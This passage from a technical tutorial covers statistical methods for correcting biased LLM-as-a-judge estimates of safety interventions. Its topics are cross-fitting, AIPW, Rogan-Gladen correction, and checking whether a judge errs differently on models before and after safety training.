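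*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled cases are not a random sample of the test. For example, an evaluator may have responses labelled by humans last year, half of them harmful, and a new test in which few are. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. That assumption fails when the harm rate changes. In this example, missed harms become rarer and false alarms more common. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the true rate was 0.5 in the test and varied from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled set, and their estimator was the only one of the five compared that stayed unbiased throughout.

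They also work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. Their condition is hard to meet when harm is uncommon. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and its labels are unlimited, both must exceed about 0.89 for a harm rate of 20%, and about 0.93 for the protected model's rate of 9%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

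The developer in the example doesn't need this correction, because the 400 labelled prompts are a random sample of the 4,000. The correction is the better choice when the evaluator has only old labels and the harm rate has changed. The evaluator must then assume that the judge detects harm as reliably in the new responses as in the old ones, which may be false if the new harms are subtler. To check that assumption, the evaluator needs reference labels on some new responses, and if the evaluator picks those responses at random, AIPW can use the labels directly.

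## Cross-fitting step by step and what it guarantees

The prediction f in the example came from an earlier round of testing. Most evaluators have no earlier round, so they train f on the same labelled prompts they use to correct it, and a flexible model can memorise those labels. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the judge on the 400 labels until it reproduces all of them but learns nothing that carries over to other prompts. Then f equals D on the labelled prompts and J, the judge's old answer, on the other 3,600. The errors D − f on the labelled prompts are all zero, so the correction is zero and the AIPW estimate is the average of f, 0.146. The influence values give a standard error of 0.0066 and an interval of 0.132 to 0.159. This interval is close to the one from the judge alone (0.137 to 0.163) and also excludes 0.11, but the developer now believes that human labels have corrected the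 estimate.

Partial memorisation causes the same problems to a lesser degree. If the fine-tuning halved each error on the labelled prompts and changed nothing elsewhere, the estimate would be 0.125, with an interval of 0.107 to 0.143. The estimate would still be too high, and the interval would be a third narrower than it should be.

Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each prompt's label with a model that was not trained on that label. The memorising judge then returns J for every held-out prompt, labelled or not, so its errors on the labelled prompts reappear. The estimate becomes 0.105 with an interval of 0.078 to 0.132. This is the same result as AIPW with the raw J, so the fine-tuning neither helped nor harmed the estimate.

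### The procedure on the 4,000 prompts

With five folds, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Split the 4,000 prompts at random into five folds of 800. Splitting the labelled and unlabelled prompts separately gives each fold exactly 80 labelled prompts.
2. Set fold 1 aside and train f on the 320 labelled prompts in the other four folds.
3. Use this f to predict D for all 800 prompts in fold 1, and compute f + (R/p)(D − f) for each of them.
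4. Do the same for the other folds, training a new f each time.
5. Average the 4,000 values to get the estimate, and compute its standard error from the influence values as before.

The simplest f to train is a set of three averages: the mean of D among the training prompts where J is +1, 0 and −1. With one random split of the example's data, the five rounds look like this:

| Fold set aside | f where J = +1 | f where J = 0 | f where J = −1 | Average f in the fold | Average error on its 80 labels | Fold's estimate |
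|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | −0.008 | −0.833 | 0.106 | 0.011 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.000 | −0.800 | 0.109 | −0.042 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.741 | −0.008 | −0.833 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.754 | −0.008 | −1.000 | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.759 | −0.008 | −0.833 | 0.111 | −0.001 | 0.110 |

(Because of rounding, the last column can differ by 0.001 from the sum of the two before it.)

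The average of the five estimates is 0.106. The pooled influence values have a standard deviation of 0.841, so the standard error is 0.0133 and the interval is 0.080 to 0.132. The developer got almost the same result with f from an earlier round. Each fold's estimate rests on 80 labels and has a standard error of about 0.03, so fold 2 may differ from the others by chance.

The proof that AIPW is unbiased requires that f not depend on the labels used to correct it. Cross-fitting meets this requirement because the f used for each fold is trained only on the other four. The estimate is therefore unbiased at any sample size, even if the model badly overfits its training labels, provided the evaluator set the labelling probability.

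Three averages can hardly overfit 400 labels. If the developer fitted them once to all the labels, without folds, the estimate would still be 0.106, and the error variance would be 0.059 instead of 0.060. Kennedy explains that an evaluator may skip cross-fitting in large samples if f comes from a simple enough family of functions. Smooth models with a few parameters and bounded functions that never decrease both qualify. PPI++ can therefore choose its weight on the same labels it uses for the correction, and isotonic calibration can do the same with its curve. Random forests may not qualify, and it isn't safe to assume that a fine-tuned language model does.

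### Folds, repeated splits and tuning

The number of folds does not affect the large-sample theory as long as it stays fixed while the sample grows, but it does matter with 400 labels. Two folds leave 200 labels for training each f, five leave 320 and ten leave 360. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of data sets and simulations. Their explanation is that fitting the auxiliary models seems to be the harder part, so it helps to give it more of the data. Going from five folds to ten doubles the number of training runs but adds only 40 labels to each.

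When the folds are equal in size, averaging the five fold estimates of the benefit gives the same number as pooling all 4,000 values. The two methods give different estimates of the relative reduction, because an average of five ratios differs from the ratio of two pooled averages. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend pooling because it can reduce the effect of a fold with an unusual denominator.

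A different random split would have given a slightly different estimate, so Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with several splits and reporting the median estimate. To get the standard error, the evaluator squares each split's standard error, adds the squared distance between that split's estimate and the median, and takes the square root of the median of these sums. Suppose five splits gave 0.103, 0.105, 0.106, 0.107 and 0.108, each with a standard error near 0.0133. The median is 0.106 and the combined standard error is still 0.0133. If the estimates varied by as much as their standard errors, the combined standard error would be noticeably larger. Fixing the number of splits in advance also prevents the developer from trying splits until one gives a favorable result.

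Every decision that uses the labels should be made within the training folds, including the choice of learning method, its settings and the variables it uses. For a language-model judge, these decisions also include the wording of its instructions and the choice of any labelled examples in its prompt. If the developer rewrites the instructions after reading the raters' verdicts on all 400 prompts, information about every label leaks into f, and splitting the prompts into folds afterwards does not remove it. The developer can instead tune on a further split of the 320 training labels. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, November 2026), a simulation study, did this for most of its models. With 1,200 cases, fitting the study's most elaborate model took 44 seconds without cross-fitting and 210 seconds with it.

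### The three parts of the error

To see what cross-fitting achieves and what it leaves alone, Kennedy splits the estimation error into three parts. Let m again be the expected value of D given everything observed about a prompt and its responses, and let p̂ be the labelling probability that the evaluator uses, which may differ from the true p. Write φ for a prompt's influence value computed with m and p, and φ̂ for the value computed with f and p̂. Then

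estimate − benefit = average of φ + overfitting term + remainder.

The average of φ is ordinary sampling error. Its terms are independent and have mean zero, so the central limit theorem applies. The confidence interval uses the standard error of this average. An estimator with no other error would reach the efficiency bound.

The overfitting term is the average of φ̂ − φ over the sample minus the average it would have over new prompts. If f has memorised the sample, the two averages can differ greatly. Kennedy shows in a few lines that cross-fitting makes the term small. When the training folds are held fixed, f is a fixed function fitted without the held-out prompts, so the term has mean zero. Its variance is at most the average squared size of φ̂ − φ divided by the number of held-out prompts. As f improves with more data, φ̂ − φ shrinks, so the overfitting term shrinks faster than 1/√n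 and becomes negligible beside the sampling error. The argument uses only means and variances, so it puts no limit on how complicated f can be. In the example, the three averages differ a little from one training set to the next, which makes the overfitting term about 0.0017 in size, against a standard error of 0.0133. The standard error is computed from errors on held-out labels, so it already allows for this term.

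Splitting the sample for this purpose is nearly half a century old, by Kennedy's account. It also lets evaluators use models with many more variables. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite the example of a sparse regression with s important variables. Without sample splitting, the theory requires s² to be much smaller than the number of cases, n, but with splitting only s has to be much smaller than n. For 400 cases, splitting raises the limit on s from well under 20 to well under 400.

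The remainder is the expected value of

(p/p̂ − 1) × (m − f).

Cross-fitting does not affect the remainder. In the example, the developer set the labelling probability, so p̂ = p. This makes the first factor zero, so the remainder is zero whatever f is. If the evaluator has to estimate the labelling probability, the remainder is a product of two models' errors.

Suppose the raters randomly skip a fifth of the prompts on which the judge reported a prevented harm. The labelling probability on those prompts is then 0.08, but the developer still uses 0.10. Suppose also that f is the raw J, which equals 1 on these prompts although raters confirm only about three quarters of them. The remainder is then (0.8 − 1) × (0.75 − 1) = 0.05 on the 17.5% of prompts concerned, or about 0.009 overall. The estimate is too high because the correction includes too few of the judge's false alarms. If f were 0.77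 instead of 1 on these prompts, the same error in the labelling probability would add less than 0.001.

A bias of 0.009 is about 0.6 standard errors, which reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 90%. With ten times as many prompts and labels, the standard error falls by a factor of 3.2 but the bias does not change, so coverage drops to about 49%. For coverage to improve with more data, the product of the two errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n.

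### The theorem

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the cross-fitted interval has the right coverage in large samples. Let θ be the target quantity, θ̂ the cross-fitted estimate from N cases, σ² the variance of the influence values φ, and σ̂² its estimate from the pooled φ̂. Under the theorem's conditions,

√N(θ̂ − θ)/σ = (1/√N) Σ φ/σ + a term that vanishes as N grows,

and the left-hand side approaches a standard normal distribution. For the interval θ̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√N, it follows that

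the largest value of |coverage − 0.95|, over all the distributions that meet the conditions, approaches 0.

When N is large, the evaluator can calculate the interval as if the fitted models were the true functions, without adding a term for the models' errors.

The word "largest" means that a single N is large enough to bring coverage close to 95% for all the distributions. The usual, weaker result is that coverage approaches 95% for each distribution separately, which still allows some distribution to have very poor coverage at any given N. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the stronger guarantee can fail for estimators without the correction built into AIPW.

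The conditions matter more to the evaluator than the formula:

- The cases are independent. (Prompts from shared templates are not, and need folds made of whole clusters.)
- The number of folds is fixed, and the influence values have a variance above zero and no extremely heavy tails.
- Small errors in the auxiliary models have no first-order effect on the average. Statisticians call this Neyman orthogonality. AIPW has it because the two models' errors enter the remainder only as a product.
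- Every kind of prompt has a labelling probability above some fixed positive number.
- The auxiliary models get better fast enough.

The errors usually shrink fast enough if each model's typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), because the product of the two errors then shrinks faster than 1/√n. Kennedy adds that one error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate, since only the product matters. At the rate n^(−1/4), halving the error takes 16 times as much data. This is a modest requirement for a smooth function of a few variables, but it can be out of reach with many variables. Kennedy gives an example with 50 variables and a function with five derivatives, where no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/12). At that rate, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

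When the evaluator knows the labelling probability, the demand almost disappears. Chernozhukov and colleagues require only that f converges to m at some rate, however slow, and a valid interval doesn't need even that. As Kennedy notes, the overfitting term also vanishes if f converges to the wrong function, and the remainder is still zero because the probability is known. The interval is then valid, but wider than the narrowest one the efficiency bound allows. A developer who draws the labelled prompts at random therefore doesn't need to assume anything about how well the judge or the fine-tuning works.

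The theorem describes a limit and gives no sample size at which coverage reaches, say, 94%. The accuracy of the normal approximation depends mainly on the 400 labels rather than the 4,000 prompts, because the labelled errors dominate the variance. If the developer generated a million prompts and still labelled 400, the labelling probability would be 0.0004, each labelled error would count 2,500 times, and the normal approximation would be no better. With a few dozen labels, the approximation can be poor.

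### Double robustness

If the evaluator estimates both the labelling probability and f, the remainder goes to zero as long as one of the two models converges to the truth, because the remainder is a product of their errors. The estimate then converges to the right answer, which is why AIPW is called doubly robust. This property matters most when nobody set the probabilities, as in records of a deployed system where different users got different versions of a model for reasons the evaluator has to reconstruct.

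Double robustness makes the estimate consistent but does not guarantee the interval's coverage. Suppose p̂ converges to p but f converges to the wrong function. The factor m − f then stays roughly constant, so the remainder shrinks only as fast as the error in p̂. With a flexible learning method, that is slower than 1/√n, the rate at which the interval narrows. For example, suppose the remainder is half a standard error with 4,000 cases and shrinks like n^(−1/3). Coverage is 92%. With 400,000 cases, the remainder is about a fifth of its former size, so the estimate has improved, but the standard error is a tenth of its former size. The remainder is therefore 1.1 standard errors, and coverage falls to 81%.

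Kennedy mentions as an exception that the remainder can itself behave like a sample average if both models have only a few parameters. It then adds to the variance. The usual standard error, computed from the influence values, leaves out this contribution, but the evaluator can use a different standard error that includes it.

### What simulations find

Chernozhukov and colleagues built an artificial example to isolate the bias from overfitting. They took a nearly perfect prediction and added a small fraction of each training case's own noise to it, with the fraction shrinking as the sample grew. When they used the full sample both to form the prediction and to estimate the effect, the estimates from repeated samples clustered clearly to one side of the true value, even though the model was excellent by the usual standards. Two-fold cross-fitting with the same kind of prediction removed the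 bias completely and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

Cross-fitting helps less with the other faults of real learning methods. Weckstein and colleagues simulated studies in which some people received a treatment for reasons that also affected the outcome. The analyst had to estimate both the propensity (each person's chance of treatment) and the expected outcome, so the remainder was not zero. They generated 200 data sets for each of three sample sizes (200, 1,200 and 5,000). The analyst saw the four variables that drove treatment and outcome in the simple scenario, but only distorted versions of them in the complex one. The table below gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with 1,200 cases, using targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE), which is equivalent to AIPW in large samples.

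| Auxiliary models | Simple, no cross-fitting | Simple, cross-fitted | Complex, no cross-fitting | Complex, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 96% | 96% | 5% | 5% |
| Random forest | 44% | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| Highly adaptive lasso | 88% | 90% | 40% | 43% |
| Ensemble of forests, boosted trees and additive models | 85% | 95% | 44% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 94% | 98% | 86% | 93% |
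| Mitra | 95% | 96% | 91% | 94% |

The highly adaptive lasso is a flexible regression method with strong theoretical guarantees. TabPFN and Mitra are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They take the labelled cases as input and predict new ones without further training. Coverage was 94% when the true functions were used instead of fitted ones. With 200 data sets, coverage above about 92.5% is indistinguishable from 95%.

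Cross-fitting can correct a random forest's standard errors without removing its bias. In the simple scenario, the average reported standard error was 62% of the actual spread of the estimates without cross-fitting and 105% with it, so cross-fitting gave the intervals about the right width. They still missed the true effect too often because the estimates were biased by 9% of the effect. In the complex scenario, the bias was 19% with or without cross-fitting.

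Ordinary regression cannot overfit much, and its standard errors were accurate in both scenarios. But in the complex scenario its estimates were off by 30%, and coverage was 5%. For most methods other than the two pre-trained networks, coverage in that scenario tended to get worse as the sample grew, because the bias shrank more slowly than the standard error. The product condition predicts this pattern when the models learn too slowly.

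TabPFN and Mitra were the only methods that did well in both scenarios. With 1,200 or 5,000 cases, they often did well without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting sometimes made their intervals wider than necessary. But with 200 cases, TabPFN's coverage in the simple scenario was 66% without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting raised it by 27.5 percentage points. TabPFN had memorised who received the treatment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.95 at telling treated from untreated people when their own records were in its input, and about 0.71 when they were not. It also memorised who was treated in a second set of simulations, which used real records of pregnancies with 58 variables and 1,000 cases. Without cross-fitting, it separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly although the treatment was only weakly predictable, and coverage was 58% with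 TMLE and 85% with AIPW.

A language-model judge with labelled examples in its prompt works in a similar way, because it learns from those examples even though its weights stay fixed. Weckstein and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge can overfit without training and therefore needs folds. When the judge predicts the label for a prompt, that prompt's own label should not be among the examples.

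The low coverage in the complex scenario should not alarm a developer who chose the labelled prompts at random, because it comes mainly from the remainder, which a known labelling probability removes. The evidence on overfitting is more relevant to this developer, though Weckstein and colleagues tested only continuous outcomes, and D takes just three values.

Zheng, Bonvini and Guo (2026), in *Perturbed Double Machine Learning*, isolate the remainder's effect by simulating 1,000 cases with 500 variables, of which between 5 and 100 mattered. They used cross-fitting throughout. As more variables mattered, the bias grew rapidly while the standard error stayed accurate, so the intervals had the correct width for sampling error but missed the true value more often. Their remedy is to refit the auxiliary models many times with artificial noise added to the outcomes, producing an estimate and an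 interval each time. They discard refits whose estimates lie too far from the original one and report the union of the remaining intervals. The idea is that at least one draw of artificial noise will nearly cancel the real noise. They prove that this restores coverage when the auxiliary models are sparse linear regressions. For general machine-learning methods, they offer an informal argument and simulations.

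### Is a better estimator possible?

A different estimator might have a smaller remainder. Higher-order estimators estimate part of the remainder from pairs or larger groups of cases and subtract it. Some of them provably beat AIPW when the true functions are known to be smooth. But evaluators who use a language model or a random forest usually know only how well it predicts, not whether the function it is learning is smooth.

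Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, asked what is possible with that knowledge alone. They take the fitted models as given and assume only that each lies within a stated distance of the truth. For three target quantities, they prove that no estimator has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than that of the standard corrected estimator, the counterpart of AIPW for those quantities. One of the three is the expected conditional covariance, which measures how far treatment and outcome move together among otherwise similar cases. Its remainder is also a product of two errors. If r and s are the largest possible average squared errors of the two models, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times

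r × s + 1/n,

and the standard estimator achieves this rate. The average effect of a treatment was not among the three quantities, but Jin and Syrgkanis later proved the corresponding result for it.

An estimator with the smallest possible worst-case error can still be a poor choice. In a classic example by Charles Stein, the obvious way to estimate three or more unrelated averages has this property, yet another method has a smaller mean squared error whatever the true averages are. Statisticians call the beaten estimator inadmissible. *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, June 2026) proves that something similar happens to the standard corrected estimator under Balakrishnan and colleagues' assumptions. The theorems cover particular quantities and don't show that cross-fitted estimators are inadmissible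 in general.

Liu and colleagues show that the standard estimator is inadmissible for the expected conditional variance and for two of the three quantities in the 2023 paper, both of which are sums or integrals of squares. In each case they construct a second-order estimator whose mean squared error, in large samples, exceeds the standard estimator's by at most a negligible fraction. When the auxiliary models may be inaccurate enough for the remainder to matter, the second-order estimator's mean squared error is clearly smaller for some distributions.

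The proof depends on the sign of the bias. For these quantities the remainder is an average of squared errors, so every part of it biases the estimate in the same direction, and removing any part brings the estimate closer to the truth. For AIPW the remainder is a product of two different errors, and its parts can have opposite signs. If one part is +0.010 and another is −0.009, the total bias is 0.001. A second-order estimator that removed only the first part would leave a bias of −0.009, which is nine times as large in size.

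For that reason Liu and colleagues do not claim inadmissibility for the expected conditional covariance, where neither estimator dominates the other, or for the average treatment effect. Estimating the mean of D when most labels are missing is mathematically the same problem as estimating the average outcome under a treatment, so their result is not a reason to avoid AIPW in the example. They also state that neither estimator dominates when the product-of-errors condition holds, which it does when the labelling probability is known, because the product is then zero.

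The two papers disagree more about what the mathematics justifies than about the mathematics itself. Some analysts have cited the optimality result as a reason to use the standard estimator. Liu and colleagues object that neither optimality nor inadmissibility helps in judging an interval, since even an estimator with the best achievable worst case may have a large bias. They recommend using the difference between the second-order estimate and the standard one to test for bias. For an average treatment effect with estimated propensities, a large difference is evidence that the product of the errors is too big for the usual justification of the interval to hold. A small difference does not show that the bias is harmless, because without further assumptions no test can detect every harmful bias, even with unlimited data.

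## Checking whether the judge errs differently after the intervention

If a judge has the same error rates on the models before and after the intervention, it will get the size of the benefit wrong but the direction right on average, as long as it does better than guessing. If its error rates differ between the two models, it can get the direction wrong too. Safety training makes this likely because it changes how a model writes as well as what it reveals. The trained model may refuse more briefly, add warnings or suggest a safer alternative. A judge that is sensitive to length or warnings will then have different error rates on the new responses.

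### Why the errors do not cancel

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published error rates for its own safety judge in October 2026 (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). On responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the judge passed 16.4% of those that humans had labeled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those they had labeled safe.

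Suppose an intervention cuts the true harm rate from 30% to 10%. With these error rates, the judge would flag 0.30 × 0.836 + 0.70 × 0.379 = 51.6% of responses before the intervention and 42.5% after it, so the true reduction of 20 points would appear as 9.1 points. Suppose instead that the judge flags only 20% of the new model's safe responses, because they read more like refusals. It would flag 26.4% of the new model's responses overall, and the reduction would appear as 25 points. If the new style instead led the judge to flag 50% of safe responses, harm would appear to have increased by nearly 2 points.

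The general formula uses Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. If the index and the starting error rates come from the unprotected model, and h is the protected model's true harm rate, then

judge's difference = index × benefit + (1 − h) × fall in false-flag rate + h × fall in sensitivity.

In the MLCommons case the index is 0.457, so the first term is 9.1 points and the second is 0.90 × 17.9 = 16.1 points. The second term does not depend on the benefit, so an intervention that changed only the style of the safe responses would seem to prevent 16 harms per hundred. Because h is small after successful safety training, a change in the false-flag rate shifts the measured benefit much more than an equal change in sensitivity. Maple and colleagues tuned their judge to miss few hazards, which tends to raise the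 false-flag rate. This tuning is sensible for catching dangerous responses but makes a before-and-after comparison harder.

In the developer's example, the judge's difference of 0.150 exceeds the benefit of 0.110, which equal error rates could not produce. The 400 labelled prompts show where the excess comes from:

| | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to the raters | 80 | 36 |
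| Harmful responses the judge missed | 8 (10%) | 4 (11%) |
| Harmless, according to the raters | 320 | 364 |
| Harmless responses the judge flagged | 33 (10.3%) | 11 (3.0%) |

The judge misses about the same share of harmful responses from both models, but it flags more than three times as many of the unprotected model's harmless responses as of the protected model's.

MLCommons grades each system relative to a fixed reference system, which removes some of the error common to all of them. Maple and colleagues warn that the comparison does not remove errors that vary with the length and format of responses. Three of their eight systems appeared safer under attack than without it. One possible explanation they give is that the judge failed to understand disguised responses.

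### How much a safety judge's errors vary

A judge's error rates also depend on the subject of the response. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), compares its judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses about weapons and cyberattacks. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed 11% of the harmful responses about cyberattacks, 19% for chemical weapons, 23% for radiological and nuclear weapons, 27% for explosives and 33% for biological weapons. Each of these five rates comes from 42 to 60 harmful responses, so subjects with similar rates may not differ, but the intervals for cyberattacks (5 to 24%) and biological weapons (23 to 46%) barely overlap.

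An intervention can therefore change a judge's overall miss rate without changing its miss rate on any one subject. If half of the harmful responses were about cyberattacks and half were about biology, the judge would miss 22% of them. Training that removed only the cyberattack responses would raise the overall miss rate to 33%.

For two of the four models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final human labels included no harmful responses, so there was no way to estimate how many the judge would miss. Any successful intervention creates the same difficulty by making harmful responses rarer. In the example, the judge's sensitivity on the protected model is estimated from 36 harmful responses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 96%.

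A judge's accuracy depends on its procedure as well as its language model. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran five published judging procedures on the same language model and found that they differed noticeably in how well they matched human labels. On 330 responses that excluded outright refusals, one procedure agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successful attacks it reported were also labelled successful by humans. A judge's overall accuracy therefore gives little indication of how far off its measured harm rate will be.

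A judge may also score related models too highly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because they often chose the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pair of model and judge. They studied the correctness of answers, not harm, but developers who use their own models to judge their own models have reason to check for this bias.

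*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a judge compares answers in pairs, an evaluator cannot estimate its preference for certain styles from its verdicts alone, and so cannot subtract it. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor elaboration, and every mixture of the two explanations fits the verdicts equally well. On 48 sets of real verdicts, having 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The same ambiguity affects harm labels, because safety training changes style and harmfulness together. Xu and colleagues found two remedies. The evaluator can collect a few trusted labels and check whether a proposed correction improves agreement with them, or can show the judge the same content written in two styles. The second remedy measures only the effect of style, so an evaluator who wants to measure the intervention's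 benefit still needs reference labels.

### When one calibration serves both models

A developer often has reference labels for the old model from an earlier test. The developer could use them to measure the judge's error rates and then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models, which would halve the labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls this shared calibration and compares it with model-specific calibration, which uses separate labels for each model.

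The test compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The answer key gave the true label of every response. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B were the judges. Each judge received the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and assessed whether the reasoning led to the right answer. A random third of the questions formed the labelled set, and the rest formed the test set. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma 3 a new model without labels.

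Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, Youden's index for each model and the difference between the two indices. (Fiedler calls the index J, but it is unrelated to the judge's difference J in the example.) Both diagnostics gave poor results on the biology questions. With Mistral Large as judge, the index was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. With the other judge, the index was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen.

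Gemma 3 was in fact more accurate by 0.048. The table gives each method's estimate of that difference, with its 95% interval:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, model-specific | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
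| PPI++, model-specific, half the labelled set | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, model-specific, whole labelled set | 0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | 0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

Shared calibration more than doubled the judge's error with Mistral Large and increased it by about 60% with Gemma 4 31B. When the judge is assumed to have the same error rates on both models, the specificity cancels out of the difference, and the correction divides the judge's difference by the index, giving −0.127/0.382, or about −0.33. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign, so shared calibration can never correct a comparison in which the judge picks the wrong winner. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has the same limitation when its labels must come from another model, because it then reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

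In the developer's example, shared calibration would give an estimated benefit of 0.188, which is 0.150 divided by the unprotected model's index of 0.797. The true benefit is 0.110, and Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates for the two models gives 0.104.

On the mathematics questions, shared calibration gave wrong estimates even though the diagnostics looked good. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of 0.003. The judges' indices were between 0.40 and 0.67, and for both judges the interval for the difference in indices included zero. Shared calibration still put the difference in accuracy at −0.089 and −0.057, with intervals that excluded zero. All four model-specific PPI++ intervals contained the true value. Fiedler therefore treats an interval for the difference in indices that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

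The example has the same problem. The indices are 0.797 and 0.859, and the interval for their difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, so the diagnostic detects no problem even though sharing would inflate the benefit by 70%. The interval is wide mainly because the protected model has so few harmful responses. Comparing the false-flag rates directly, 10.3% against 3.0%, shows that the judge errs differently. The index can also stay the same while both error rates change, if sensitivity and the false-flag rate fall by the same amount.

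A judge's errors sometimes cancel in the difference between two models' accuracies. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the accuracies at about 0.72 and 0.70, when the true values were 0.33 and 0.31, but its estimated difference of 0.025 was almost exactly the true 0.026. On engineering questions, the same judge estimated a difference of 0.093 when the true one was 0.012. Whether the errors have cancelled cannot be determined from the judge's output alone.

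### Why PPI++ also missed

Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology also miss the true difference. This is surprising because the labelled questions were a random third of the total, and in theory PPI++ is then nearly unbiased however bad the judge is. Fiedler links the failure to the judges' poor quality. But in Fiedler's own derivation, the weight that PPI++ gives the judge approaches zero as the index does, so the estimate approaches the average of the reference labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed close to 95% coverage even with the weakest judges.

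An unlucky split is probably a large part of the explanation. All four intervals use the same labelled third of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one miss than to three independent ones. Fiedler also treats the models' accuracy on the other two thirds as the truth. That accuracy has its own sampling error, so a sound 95% interval would miss it more than 5% of the time. Even after allowing for that error, the published intervals imply a gap of nearly three standard errors, which a random split would produce less than 1% of the time. Telling bad luck from a fault in the procedure would take many repeated splits, like the 1,000 that Chen and colleagues made of Chatbot Arena data.

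The result is still a useful warning about weak judges. When the index is near zero, the judge adds little information to the reference labels, so any accident in which cases were labelled directly affects the estimate.

### Testing the average error on each model

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a more direct check. They train a prediction f of the reference label on one model's responses and collect a small random sample of reference labels for each other model. The residual is the reference label minus f. The average residual for a model is the amount by which that model's estimate is off, so an average of zero means the prediction is right on average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per model.

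An experiment tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five systems: a base model (Llama 3.3 70B), the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful and confusing. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every response. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment tests the statistics but not whether either model agrees with people. The prediction f converted GPT-4.1-nano's scores to GPT-5's scale, and some versions also accounted for response length.

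With f trained on the base model, three of the four other systems passed the test. The fourth, a deliberately unhelpful model, failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so f greatly overrated its responses. A model that bad is easy to catch. The failure was subtler in a separate test on programming problems, where GPT-4o-mini judged its own code and its average residual was −0.065.

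The experiment also measured coverage over 50 repetitions. The table gives ranges over several sample sizes, with reference labels for 5% or 25% of the prompts:

| How the 95% interval was computed | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating f as exact | 15 to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for error in f | 70 to 89% |
| Calibrated scores plus average residual, refitting f in each bootstrap sample | 93 to 99% |

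The last method is a form of AIPW. These figures exclude the unhelpful model, so they describe coverage when the calibration carries over from one model to another.

Passing the test is weak evidence against bias when few prompts are labelled. In the developer's example, the residuals D − J have a standard deviation of 0.26, so their average over 100 labelled prompts has a standard error of 0.026. The test would miss a bias of 0.05, nearly half the benefit, about half the time. A developer who labels 100 prompts, passes the test and then reports the uncorrected estimate would often publish a badly wrong interval. The estimate should include the average residual whether or not it differs significantly from zero.

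The judge's errors can also average zero because they cancel, for example when it overrates long responses and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate tests for subgroups and for different ranges of the score. These tests matter if the developer wants to know the benefit for each topic, or if the mix of prompts in real use differs from the mix in the test.

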